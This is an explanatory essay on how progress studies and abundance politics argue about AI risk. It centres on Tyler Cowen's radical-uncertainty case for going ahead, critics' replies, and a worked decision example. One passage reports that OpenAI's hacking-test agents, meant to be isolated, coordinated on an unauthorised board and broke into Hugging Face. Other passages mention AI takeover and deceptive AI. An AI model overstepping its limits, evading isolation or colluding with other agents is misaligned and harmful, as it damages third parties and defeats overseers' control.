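# Progress studies and abundance politics on AI: the moderate case for going faster

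## What progress studies and abundance politics are

Progress studies and abundance politics are two overlapping movements, both mainly American, whose members want more science, more building and fewer procedural obstacles to either. Progress studies, which dates from 2019, is a loose network of writers, researchers and company founders who ask why living standards rose so much over the past two centuries and how to make them rise faster. Abundance politics got its name in 2022 and is closer to ordinary party politics. Its supporters want government to increase the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and inventions, partly by removing rules that block construction and partly by improving state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

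Both movements began with other concerns but have had to take a position on artificial intelligence. Most of their writers want AI developed, often quickly. Many of them also think it could do catastrophic harm, and they disagree about how much caution that possibility justifies.

### Progress studies

In July 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling for a new discipline. *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an excerpt on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen and Collison argue that no broad intellectual movement exists to understand progress or speed it up. For example, they say, anyone who wants to know how to find and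 train the best students has to gather the answer from psychometricians, sociologists, anthropologists, education researchers and economists, who don't necessarily go to the same conferences or publish in the same journals.

New Savanna's *A call for progress studies* (2019) quotes Cowen and Collison on the kind of question they had in mind. They noted that discoveries that raised everyone's standard of living came out of tiny geographic pockets, with modern examples including Silicon Valley for software and the Basel region for life sciences. They asked why Silicon Valley happened in California rather than Japan or Boston, and whether anyone could create such conditions on purpose. They described the proposed field as closer to medicine than to biology, since its practitioners would try to treat the patient as well as understand the disease.

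Historians objected to progress studies in The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?*, which argues that scholars have studied progress for centuries and that innovators who ignored that scholarship have done devastating damage to the planet and to society. Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that the original essay discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. His reply addresses the charge of ignorance but does less to answer the other half of the objection, that words like "successful" and "brilliant" already contain a judgement about whose progress counts.

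The essay gave rise to publications and organizations more than to an academic discipline. The early responses Collison lists on his website include a new online magazine, *Works in Progress* (which Stripe's publishing arm later took over), and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy. Jason Crawford, a software engineer and start-up founder, had been writing a blog on the history of technology called The Roots of Progress. In Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on the Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he describes how it went from a hobby in early 2017 to a full-time job and then to an institute, which now trains other writers through a fellowship. In 2021 Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science funding and other federal policy. Its stated mission is to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding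 humanity's future", so the worry about risk was there from the start.

Since 2024 Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute has held a yearly Progress Conference in Berkeley. More than 350 people came in 2025, according to the institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2026*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the keynote speakers. The October 2026 programme, published in the institute's *Progress Conference 2026* (2026), had one track on AI and robotics and another on security and resilience, which included AI safety, pandemic preparedness and cryptography. An account of the first conference on the same page, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a good answer to the historians. He compares progress studies to gender studies, in that the studying is the core of a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want radical change.

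### Abundance politics

Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, proposed an "abundance agenda" there in January 2022 and was discussing it on the radio within days. WBUR's *Is abundance the answer to America's problems?* (2022) summarizes the agenda as more spending, building and education to increase the supply of essential goods and services. Thompson complained that the country's leaders spent too much time venting and too little inventing. Americans had just lived through shortages of masks, then tests, then vaccines, and he tied those shortages to a longer decline in physical-world progress during an age of extraordinary communications technology.

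Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, reached a similar position from the left. In 2021 he argued that progressives should take innovation as seriously as affordability, a view known as supply-side progressivism. He and Thompson published their book *Abundance* in March 2025. Thompson said in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that his first article had been mainly about medical supplies, housing and energy, and that reporting for the book persuaded him the same principles applied across science and technology. Klein and Thompson argue that many shortages result from decisions a society could have made differently, a problem they call "chosen scarcity."

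In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, Farrell reads the book as a single question, applied to one issue after another, of whether more supply would solve the problem. The book suggests that scarcity feeds much of the conflict in American politics, but it does not offer a conventional list of bills. Two other books on similar themes came out in early 2025, and the Claremont Review of Books traces all three to progressives' worry that the Democratic Party's failures in government were making it harder for the party to win. That worry is a large part of why the book became an argument about the Democrats' future as well as about zoning.

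The organised movement is broader than the book. *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026), a Breakthrough Journal article by a producer of the yearly Abundance conference, describes a post-pandemic merger of older causes, including the campaign for more housing, energy abundance, progress studies, deregulation, full employment and civil service reform. The conference began in 2024. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours technology, organised the September 2025 meeting with 13 co-hosting groups of different ideologies, and the executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) co-chaired it. FAI's event page (2025) gives a definition that most participants could accept: regulation and redistribution cannot solve every social problem, and society must also actively expand material resources, opportunity and productivity.

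The third conference is due to open on 10 December 2026. An Abundance Network invitation, *1st Annual National Abundance Citizen Member Meeting*, schedules a members' gathering in Washington for the day before. The conference will take place amid a dispute over whether the movement is finished. Weigel (2026), in *Is ‘abundance’ really dead?*, found strong progressive resistance before the midterm elections, though some Democrats were still taking up the ideas. A week after the vote, Christian Britschgi argued in Reason's *Death of the abundance agenda?* (2026) that the results had dealt a fatal blow to the idea that Democrats must embrace growth to win.

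The conference producer in Breakthrough Journal points instead to a bipartisan federal housing act and hundreds of state bills on housing and energy permits in two years. He has an obvious stake in the answer, and admits as much when discussing the movement's funding. Still, the two claims are compatible, because a party can win without campaigning on growth while legislators of both parties keep passing permit reform. He concedes that the movement has too few ordinary supporters outside the think tanks, at a time when the public is turning against both data centres and solar farms.

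### Where they overlap and where they part

The two movements share people, donors and a good deal of their policy. The Abundance Institute, one of the new abundance organisations, helps to host the Progress Conference. Crawford himself has tried to say who belongs. In June 2024 Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, traded long emails about how the progress movement differs from its neighbours (Clara Collier edits the magazine *Asterisk*, which published them). Crawford's list of strands runs as follows:

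- libertarian-leaning advocates of economic growth, who treat it as a moral imperative
- supply-side progressives, on the left
- advocates of "American dynamism", on the right
- YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who want more housing
- metascience researchers, who want to improve the institutions that fund and conduct research
- ecomodernists, who look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems

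Abundance writers would recognise most of that list as their own coalition. The two movements' policies also closely match. Crawford wants faster permits, more nuclear power and more skilled immigration, and he says practically everyone in his movement is a YIMBY.

Progress studies is at bottom a view of history and culture with policies attached, while abundance is a programme for government. Crawford thinks one of the big causes of the slowdown since about 1970 is that people stopped valuing progress, though economists still argue about how real the slowdown is. His remedies therefore include high-school courses on how industrial civilisation works, film biographies of inventors, and journalists who report a rocket test as a milestone instead of an explosion. Klein and Thompson are mostly concerned with what governments do and fail to do, and their readers include mayors and governors.

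Ruy Teixeira, a political analyst and longtime writer on the Democratic Party, noticed the contrast at the 2025 Progress Conference in Berkeley. His impressions are among the write-ups collected by the Roots of Progress Institute. He thought that abundance advocates lean somewhat left and mostly hope to become a faction of the Democratic Party, whereas the conference crowd included many conservatives and libertarians with little interest in the party. He found the mood entrepreneurial, with many founders and investors present. He also found a strong optimism about technology in general, while Democratic abundance circles tend to reserve theirs for favoured goals such as clean energy. That difference matters for AI because people who are optimistic about technology in general will start out well disposed towards a powerful new one, whereas wanting cheaper homes and more solar power gives people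 no particular reason to be.

### The AI terms, and how capable AI had become

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. *Existential risk* is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. People who worry about AI often give their own estimate of this risk as a probability, called "p(doom)". Collier complains in her exchange with Crawford that one speaker may use it to mean human extinction while the other is imagining humans alive and well in a nature reserve run by machines.

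By late 2026 the subject was less speculative than it had been in 2019. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated and published "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

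The mood among insiders had shifted accordingly. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October gathering of AI researchers, executives, activists and politicians who seemed cheerful but were close to panic underneath. The organiser, Steve Newman, opened by saying that no single person could make sense of developments any longer. This is only one visitor's impression of one conference, but many of the attendees build or study these systems for a living, and the hacking incident had given them a specific reason to be afraid.

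### Effective accelerationism and effective altruism

Progress studies and abundance politics sit between two other movements. One is *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, which treats faster technological progress, especially in AI, as good in itself. Its adherents oppose nearly all restraint. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known voice for this sort of view. *Asterisk* introduced the exchange between Collier and Crawford with the hope that Andreessen would not read it and polarise everyone again.

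*Effective altruism* is the attempt to do the most good by explicit calculation, and many of the people who worry about extinction from AI come from it. Crawford describes a single line of development, from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for giving to the very poor, to spreadsheets ranking charities by lives saved per dollar, to concern for potential quadrillions of future people, and finally to extinction as the greatest cause. Collier, who is an effective altruist, says the strands were separate from the beginning. Around 2007 to 2009, one group in Oxford was promoting donations against global poverty, another group was founding the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson over whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The strands share a belief that one can quantify doing good, whatever the cause.

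The table sets out typical positions. Every cell has exceptions.

| | Is faster technology good in itself? | Is extinction risk from AI real? | May government steer technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress studies** | Good for what it does for human lives | Many think so, but often refuse to give a probability | Yes in principle; wary of licences and new agencies |
| **Abundance politics** | Good when it supplies what people need | No common position | Yes; the aim is a government that can build |
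| **e/acc** | Yes | Mostly dismissed | Almost never |
| **Effective altruism** | Depends on the technology | Yes, and for many a top priority | Yes, including restraint on the most dangerous technologies |

Progress studies is easiest to confuse with e/acc on the first question. Crawford wants progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and wants the same for everyone he cares about. He rejects the assumption that progress is automatic or automatically good. He thinks effective altruists see technology as a train that one can barely slow down, while his own movement sees progress as fragile, something that died out repeatedly before the Industrial Revolution and could do so again. If progress is that fragile, a measure that effective altruists regard as a modest delay might do lasting damage.

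On extinction, Cowen's side tends to say that there are too many unknowns for a probability estimate to mean anything, and he built a 2023 essay on this radical uncertainty. Collier finds the position too strong, because the arguments about AI start from existing technologies and look only years or decades ahead. People who refuse to estimate the risk may still worry about it. Most of the attendees Alexander talked to in 2024 were worried about safety and did not know where AI was heading, but most still awkwardly supported it out of what he called a generic loyalty to progress. He admits to a little of the same impulse. By 2025 another attendee, the chemistry-software founder Corin Wagen, was struck by the typical participant's optimism about AI for science. Both accounts are anecdotes from a self-selected crowd, but they are compatible, since people can be optimistic about AI for science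 and still worry about its safety.

The camps disagree less on the third question than their quarrels suggest. Effective altruists like the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Crawford agrees that society can and should steer technology this way, but he objects that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will turn out harmful. He grants that people can work it out in some cases, such as parts of synthetic biology. But he hears far more advocacy of the principle than analysis of particular fields, and without that analysis the idea becomes a general call to slow down. Collier says effective altruists have no single set of policies on AI.

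Effective altruists and progress people sometimes want the same thing for different reasons. Collier recalls talking with effective altruist friends about who might pay for a study of far-UVC, a germicidal light that could clean the air in buildings. Her friends wanted it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She guessed that progress people would want it because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity, and about two days later Crawford posted that same argument.

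"Moderate pro-acceleration" therefore describes only some of these people well. It fits Crawford, who wants AI developed but also wants its makers to test it and prepare for its risks. It also fits Cowen, though he is at the bolder end of the range. It is less certain that it fits the abundance writers. In *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a New Republic critic sees a deep pro-AI undercurrent in abundance thought from before 2022 and links it to the movement's ties with the AI industry. This view has some support, since the producer of the Abundance conference, only half joking, lists "constructing the Machine God" alongside ending the housing crisis and quadrupling the energy supply.

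Klein fits the label only loosely. He wants more supply and a government able to provide it. Someone can think a city should approve apartments and transmission lines within months without having decided whether anyone should build the next frontier model sooner.

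## The argument from radical uncertainty

Uncertainty is radical, or Knightian (after the economist Frank Knight), when nobody has good grounds for assigning any particular probability to an outcome. A casino faces ordinary risk, since it can calculate how often a roulette wheel will pay. Someone in 1450 had no similar way to estimate how printing would change Europe. Tyler Cowen thinks people today are about as ignorant of what AI will do. He concludes that society should go ahead with it, although most people treat deep ignorance about a powerful technology as a reason for care.

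### Cowen's essay of March 2023

Cowen made the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), posted on Marginal Revolution the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He begins by saying that nearly all living Americans have taken two conditions for granted: their country has dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and technology has not changed radically. Cowen calls this living in a bubble outside history. He says AI is about to end the technological calm, and events in Ukraine or Taiwan might end American dominance too.

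The essay moves around a good deal, but its reasoning comes to this:

1. Nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had much idea of the changes to come. People can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not its medium-term or long-term effects.
2. AI is a technology of this kind. Every specific story about its future, extinction included, is therefore unlikely.
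3. Destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, so people who reason about AI from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on.
4. The old stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI. No option keeps things as they are.
5. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other threats to humanity. A society that holds back may go through the upheaval anyway and get nothing for its trouble.
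6. Society should therefore go ahead.

Cowen expects AI to be disruptive. He credits the printing press with the scientific and industrial revolutions, but notes that it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and played some part in the wars of religion. He would still choose to have it. Near the end he asks what kind of civilisation rejects more intelligence, and wonders whether a society so lacking in confidence might perish with or without AI. This is more exhortation than premise, since a society could reject a particular machine out of good judgement as well as timidity.

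He also supports work on alignment. He wants people to improve AI as engineers improve other technologies, and he has paid for some alignment research through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. This is largely consistent with his agnosticism, because a researcher can make a system more reliable without a theory of where civilisation is heading. The work still assumes that people can foresee some failures well enough to prevent them.

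### From unpredictable to unlikely

Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduces the argument to two steps: nobody can predict anything about this situation, and so it will be fine. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says people had already made the same mistake about timing, concluding that powerful AI was decades away because they had no idea when it would arrive. Cowen presumably has something better in mind, so Alexander tests three further assumptions that might make the argument work.

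Perhaps Cowen is relying on a low base rate, reasoning that since nothing has killed all of humanity so far, the estimate for AI should stay near zero until someone produces strong evidence. Alexander asks his readers to suppose that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, 100 miles long, on its way to Earth. We would be radically uncertain about what would happen, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. The base rate also depends on which past events we count. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a rate near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded its less intelligent ancestor about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. That count is crude, because a species that slowly evolves into another one has hardly fallen victim to it,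 but it shows that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument. Cowen's essay compares AI to printing and fire without giving one. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only look back on inventions that their ancestors survived.

The argument may instead depend on the number of possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, travellers who need uranium for their reactor, or long dead. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill everybody in only one, the chance of death seems to be 1%. Extending the list past two hundred with other harmless possibilities would bring it below half a percent. Alexander objects that this assumes the possibilities are equally specific and equally likely, when nothing guarantees either.

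Bridge gives a more exact example of the same error. Any particular hand of 13 cards has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, so a player who predicts an exact hand will almost certainly be wrong. But about 70% of hands contain at least one ace. Human extinction is like holding an ace, because many different sequences of events would result in it. Cowen may be right that each detailed story about AI is improbable, but the total chance that one of the bad ones comes true could still be either large or tiny.

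Radical uncertainty matters for how people read published scenarios. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, criticizes AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Real output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Pethokoukis finds these economics absurd and suggests that a scenario that depends on one absurd premise may be absurd throughout. That is a fair way to treat a scenario, but he does not dismiss superintelligence itself. He thinks it could arrive fairly soon and wants people to think hard now about its effects on the economy and national security.

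Alexander's remaining reading of Cowen's argument is that it relies on a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. He recalls the early weeks of the coronavirus, when doctors told everyone to relax because no studies showed that it spread between people, although no studies showed that it didn't. This is the least convincing of his three readings, because Cowen never says that extinction is impossible, only that it is a distant possibility, like every other future.

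Alexander's best point is that that phrase might mean 1% or 33%, and a reader who doesn't know which has learned very little. He is less careful when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should lead to a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing would then have to give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI does neither", but the probabilities of those three outcomes can't add up to 150%. As with his aliens, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. His own 33% does not come from this kind of ignorance, since he says he has thought about the question a lot.

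Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI, answered Cowen almost line by line. He agrees with Cowen that society should build more and regulate less. He thinks nearly every major invention has been good for people, and he accepted the direct risks of GPT-4. He makes an exception for machines more intelligent than humans, because they would not be tools in the way a printing press is. His forecast does not depend on a detailed scenario. Such machines would think faster and better than people, anyone could copy them, and someone would eventually give them an ambitious goal. By default they would then end up in control, because control helps with almost any goal. He says people could have made a similarly broad forecast about fire: humans would harness more of nature, multiply and come to dominate the Earth.

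Mowshowitz also argues that a person who really knew nothing about the future should expect it to go badly, because most possible arrangements of the world contain nothing that humans value. That goes too far, because companies train AI systems on human writing and select for behaviour that people want, rather than picking at random from everything that could exist. The dispute is about how well that selection will work on more capable systems. His broader argument still avoids Cowen's objection to specific scenarios, because it makes a claim only about how events end, not about their sequence. The claim may be false, but showing that would require engaging with it on its own terms, which Cowen advises against in his essay.

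Cowen's remark about how easy it is to describe destruction is a good reason to distrust the confidence of someone who has spent months arguing himself into despair. But it does not bear on whether any particular argument for danger is sound, and Mowshowitz says he almost never hears anyone reason from the difficulty of imagining a good outcome. Good outcomes may also be hard to describe because a lot has to go right for them to happen.

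The philosopher Justin Weinberg raised another difficulty in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*. He argued that it is already a bold prediction to say that AI will overturn most people's lives, and as unpredictably as fire or printing did. He also doubted that past predictions were hopeless. Writers in 1950 who imagined the year 2000 foresaw something like video calls and the spread of plastics, though not that it would seem odd to leave the cleaning to "the housewife of 2000". One commenter thought this far too generous, because the predicted plastics were dishes that would melt down the drain in hot water, and the housewife would clean her waterproof living room with a hose. Weinberg conceded that people might be as bad at predicting technology as they are at predicting society, so the exchange rather favoured Cowen's first premise.

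Cowen's other predictions are harder to defend. In the Marginal Revolution essay, he says that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, that the old stability will end fairly soon, and that no international agreement on AI is available. These are roughly medium-term forecasts, and if nobody can make such forecasts, readers have no reason to accept his.

### Refusing to put a number on doom

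Many people in progress studies share Cowen's attitude without drawing on his history of printing. In their 2024 email exchange, Collier and Crawford trace it to a difference in habits of thought. Crawford says effective altruists consider it permissible, and almost mandatory, to attach a probability to any assertion, while people in his own movement are more willing to refuse, as with p(doom). He sees the same contrast in how the two sides give away money. He jokes that effective altruists fund a project because a spreadsheet gives it an expected value of 10,483.5 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, a measure of health), while progress people look for someone brilliant with a crazy idea.

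Crawford's best example comes from Collier, who had been rereading the essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development. Bostrom thought at the time that humanity might need to build human-level AI faster to help protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. To Crawford, this shows how hard it is to foresee the details that matter. A policy based on Bostrom's view would have sped up AI, which many people worried about these technologies now consider the greater threat.

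Collier concedes that the numbers can create a false sense of rigour, and that effective altruists as a group are probably getting this one wrong, but she still defends trying to put numbers on it. She says her instincts are often mistaken, and that having to break a vague impression into separate factors makes her notice things she would otherwise have missed, even when she throws the result away.

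She doesn't accept that the risk is "fundamentally unknowable". In her view, anyone who adopts Knightian uncertainty about AI has to say that the world may be heading for the singularity (runaway technological change) or for a few more centuries of business as usual, with no way of knowing which. She doesn't believe that. She finds it more plausible to say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but anyone who says so is making a factual claim and has to defend it with facts.

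One dispute from 2026 offers a rough test of whether near-term AI is unknowable. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the arguments over whether AI will soon speed up its own development so much that progress runs away. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used OpenAI's data to argue that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress required more resources than the last. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studied data from inside Anthropic, another leading AI company, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration there. These people disagree sharply, and METR relies on figures that outsiders can't check. But they are arguing about measurements, and better measurements could prove some of them wrong, so Collier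 seems to be right at least on this point. The measurements are less useful for judging whether people could control an AI far more capable than themselves.

Forecasters can also give numbers while admitting to a great deal of ignorance. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines human-level AI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed at which AI might improve itself one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and doubts that anyone else knows it. He also leaves some room for being fundamentally wrong about everything. Even a forecast this wide is more informative than a refusal to give one, though nobody can check whether, for example, the 25% for 2027 should have been 10%.

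Many people outside progress studies also dislike such numbers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* was written in September 2026, after a researcher who had left Anthropic warned of human extinction. It mocks lab staff who sort themselves into under-10% and over-50% types, and argues that they have no framework for assigning these probabilities and usually know little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. The article still takes the warnings seriously, because AI systems often do things that the scientists didn't intend. Cowen also distrusts such estimates but is ready to proceed, so his disagreement with the article must be about something else.

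### A small danger, or no reason to wait

Cowen's premises might support either the conclusion that the danger is small or the conclusion that uncertainty gives no reason to prefer waiting to going ahead. His essay suggests both. Alexander's reply deals mainly with the first, and he is right to reject it, because ignorance about how a technology will turn out is no evidence that it will turn out well.

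The claim about waiting is better because it can hold even if the danger from AI is large, as long as waiting is dangerous too. Cowen imagines his critics asking whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't possible, since the old stability is ending anyway and people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they develop AI. In the subtitle of *AI's superintelligence gamble*, published in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis likewise says that the real debate is whether standing still is riskier than racing ahead.

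Mowshowitz replied that if everyone really had to fly some day, he would use the time before then to work on aircraft safety. This is a good answer, because people who want to slow AI down can agree with Cowen that society can't stay as it is for ever. They need only believe that society would be better prepared in five or ten years, and Cowen's point doesn't refute them unless waiting is itself dangerous.

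The argument therefore depends entirely on the dangers of waiting. Cowen mentions other existential risks that AI might have reduced, rivalry with China, and the decline of a society that is no longer willing to take risks. Progress writers would add the harms of slow growth. Each of these is a claim about the future that needs evidence. If people were equally ignorant about the effects of going ahead and of holding back, their ignorance would favor neither choice, and so would not support Cowen's advice to take the plunge.

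### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. A society can build powerful AI now or wait ten years. If AI turns out well, the future is worth 100 points. Ruin is worth 0 and is permanent. The chance of ruin, *p*, is unknown but lies between 1% and 30%. Waiting loses 5 points because the benefits arrive later, but it gives researchers a 50% chance of finding a fix that lowers the risk to 1%. If they don't find one, the society builds AI anyway at the original risk.

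Going now is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is worth ½ × 99 + ½ × 100 × (1 − *p*) − 5, which simplifies to 94.5 − 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 11%, so going is better below that and waiting is better above it.

Nobody knows *p*, but the possible mistakes differ in size. Waiting when the risk is only 1% loses 5 points, while going when the risk is 30% loses 9.5. A society that wants to minimize its largest possible mistake will therefore wait. A society that looks only at the worst case will also wait, because in that case waiting is worth 79.5 and going is worth 70. Neither rule requires anyone to say how likely the different values of *p* are, so someone who takes radical uncertainty seriously can use either. In this version of the example, uncertainty does give a reason to wait.

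The reason depends on ruin being permanent. If a failure reduced the value by only 20 points, and people then repaired the damage and carried on, going now would be worth 94 even at a 30% risk, against about 92 for waiting. Going now would also be better at every lower risk. Most inventions are like this. People tried them, some went wrong, and someone fixed them. The progress movement's preference for letting lots of people try things makes good sense in such cases. Mowshowitz and Alexander think AI may be different, while Cowen assumes it isn't when he uses fire and printing as examples.

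Permanence alone doesn't justify waiting, because the society also has to learn something. If ten years of delay produced no fix, the society would lose 5 points and then face the same risk. With these payoffs, the chance of a fix has to be above about 17% for waiting to be worthwhile, even at the top of the range. A more accurate estimate of the danger wouldn't be enough either. If life without AI were worth 60 points, going ahead would still be the better choice at a 30% risk, so learning that the risk was 30% wouldn't change the decision.

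Now suppose that another danger, such as engineered pandemics or conflict between great powers, grows during the wait, and that successful AI would remove it. The chance that this danger causes ruin is 0.3% in the first year and rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, reaching 3% in the tenth. The total over the decade is about 15%. The table shows the value of each choice. The last column is for a wait of only two years, which loses 1 point and, at the same rate of learning, gives a 13% chance of a fix.

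| Chance of ruin from AI | Go now | Wait ten years, no other danger | Wait ten years, other danger grows | Wait two years, other danger grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 94 | 79.6 | 97.1 |
| 11% | 89 | 89 | 75.3 | 88.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 84.5 | 71.5 | 80.7 |
| 30% | 70 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 72.1 |

When the other danger is growing, going ahead now beats a ten-year wait in every row. Cowen's argument depends on this situation, which is a real possibility that people tend to overlook when they treat delay as the obviously safe choice. But a two-year wait beats both alternatives when the risk from AI is 20% or 30%, because the other danger has had little time to grow. An argument against a long halt may therefore not apply to a short one.

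The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that AI would remove the other danger. If AI made no difference to that danger, people would face it whether they went ahead or waited, so it would not affect the choice. If AI made it worse, say by helping people to design pathogens, it would become a further reason to wait. Cowen says AI can help with other existential risks, but he does not say how much, or whether it might add to some of them.

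The example also bears on Crawford's refusal to estimate p(doom). Someone who won't name a figure but chooses to go, when no other danger is growing, is acting as though the risk were below 11%. Anyone who recommends a policy is committed to some rough range, even if they reasonably have no precise number, and Collier or Alexander can fairly ask what that range is.

Some informed people would put the risk outside the range in the table. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin presents lectures by Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the method that made ChatGPT possible and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. If takeover counts as ruin and the risk in the example is set to 50%, waiting ten years is worth about 59 points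 and going now is worth 50, even with the other danger growing. Waiting becomes the better choice again at a risk of about 35%. Christiano would probably slow down now, so that governments and companies can build the security and governance they will need to slow down later, when it matters more. On that view, delay is useful even if researchers find no technical fix, because it makes a later stop possible.

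### What Cowen has changed since 2023

In 2026 Cowen has been making the kind of medium-term forecast that his essay said nobody was good at. In a May keynote reported by Fortune (2026), he said that AI will change most jobs but will not bring mass unemployment. He expects the people most at risk to be Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners, not truck drivers. According to the description of a Cowen keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will keep AI from raising growth beyond about 2.5% a year, from about 2%, and running experiments and gathering data for AI will become two big new categories of job.

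He could reasonably defend this by pointing out that economists have long records of how labour markets absorb new machines and none of superintelligence. But that defence would mean that how much anyone can know about AI depends on the question, which is close to what Collier said and quite different from "No one can foresee those futures!"

The growth forecast also affects the case against waiting. A country that gave up half a percentage point of growth a year for ten years would end the decade about 5% poorer than it would have been. This happens to be about the cost of waiting in the worked example, and it is modest compared with a serious chance of ruin. Cowen's defenders would need to find a larger harm from waiting. One candidate comes from the same keynote, where he calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. If public debt keeps rising while a country waits, the danger of such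 a crisis grows with delay, though few people would consider it as bad as extinction.

Cowen also now puts more weight on inevitability. His 2023 essay was ambiguous on this point, although the editor's introduction to the Free Press reprint summed it up as an argument that AI cannot and will not be stopped. Cowen urged readers to take the plunge, as if they had a choice, and then told them they had already taken it. By the summer of 2026 he was blunter. Asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." Even if some AI companies went bankrupt, he argued, the foundations would remain, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. If he is right, there is hardly any choice between going ahead and waiting, and the useful question is which precautions to take along the way.

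But the subheading of his March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, says that it is tempting for the government to put brakes on AI and that America's enemies won't do the same. This implies that the government could slow AI down but would be unwise to try, which is different from claiming that hardly anything could slow it. It is also a claim about the harm slowing down would do, and it needs evidence about what other countries would do. In 2023 Cowen advised against arguing with his critics on their own terms, but according to Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he now challenges them to turn their fears into forecasts that an investor could use.

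## Whether financial markets show that the danger is small

Cowen's demand for forecasts that an investor could use doesn't depend on radical uncertainty. He argues that if AI is likely to end in catastrophe, the people who expect this should be able to name an investment that follows from it, and market prices should reflect some fear among investors. He sees no such investment advice from people who expect catastrophe, and no such fear reflected in prices.

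### The challenge

Cowen made an early version of the argument in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), after an informal debate at the Progress Conference in Berkeley. People who fear AI often tell him that nobody can short the apocalypse (shorting is betting that a price will fall). Cowen answers that they could profit from earlier signs of deterioration and send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before the end. In Berkeley, many of them insisted that there would be no signs, because a deceptive AI would take everyone by surprise. Cowen thought this made their case look weak. He reasoned that if markets won't fall even partly in advance, then no future evidence will persuade even a few more investors, which means the worriers are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading.

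Cowen renewed the challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a reply to the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. He argued that betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen told him to buy put options, which give the right to sell at a price fixed in advance. An "out of the money" put fixes that price below today's, so it is cheap and pays only if the market falls a long way. A worried person could keep most of their savings in shares and spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on puts. Cowen says most bad scenarios include periods of great alarm, well before everyone dies, when the puts would pay out.

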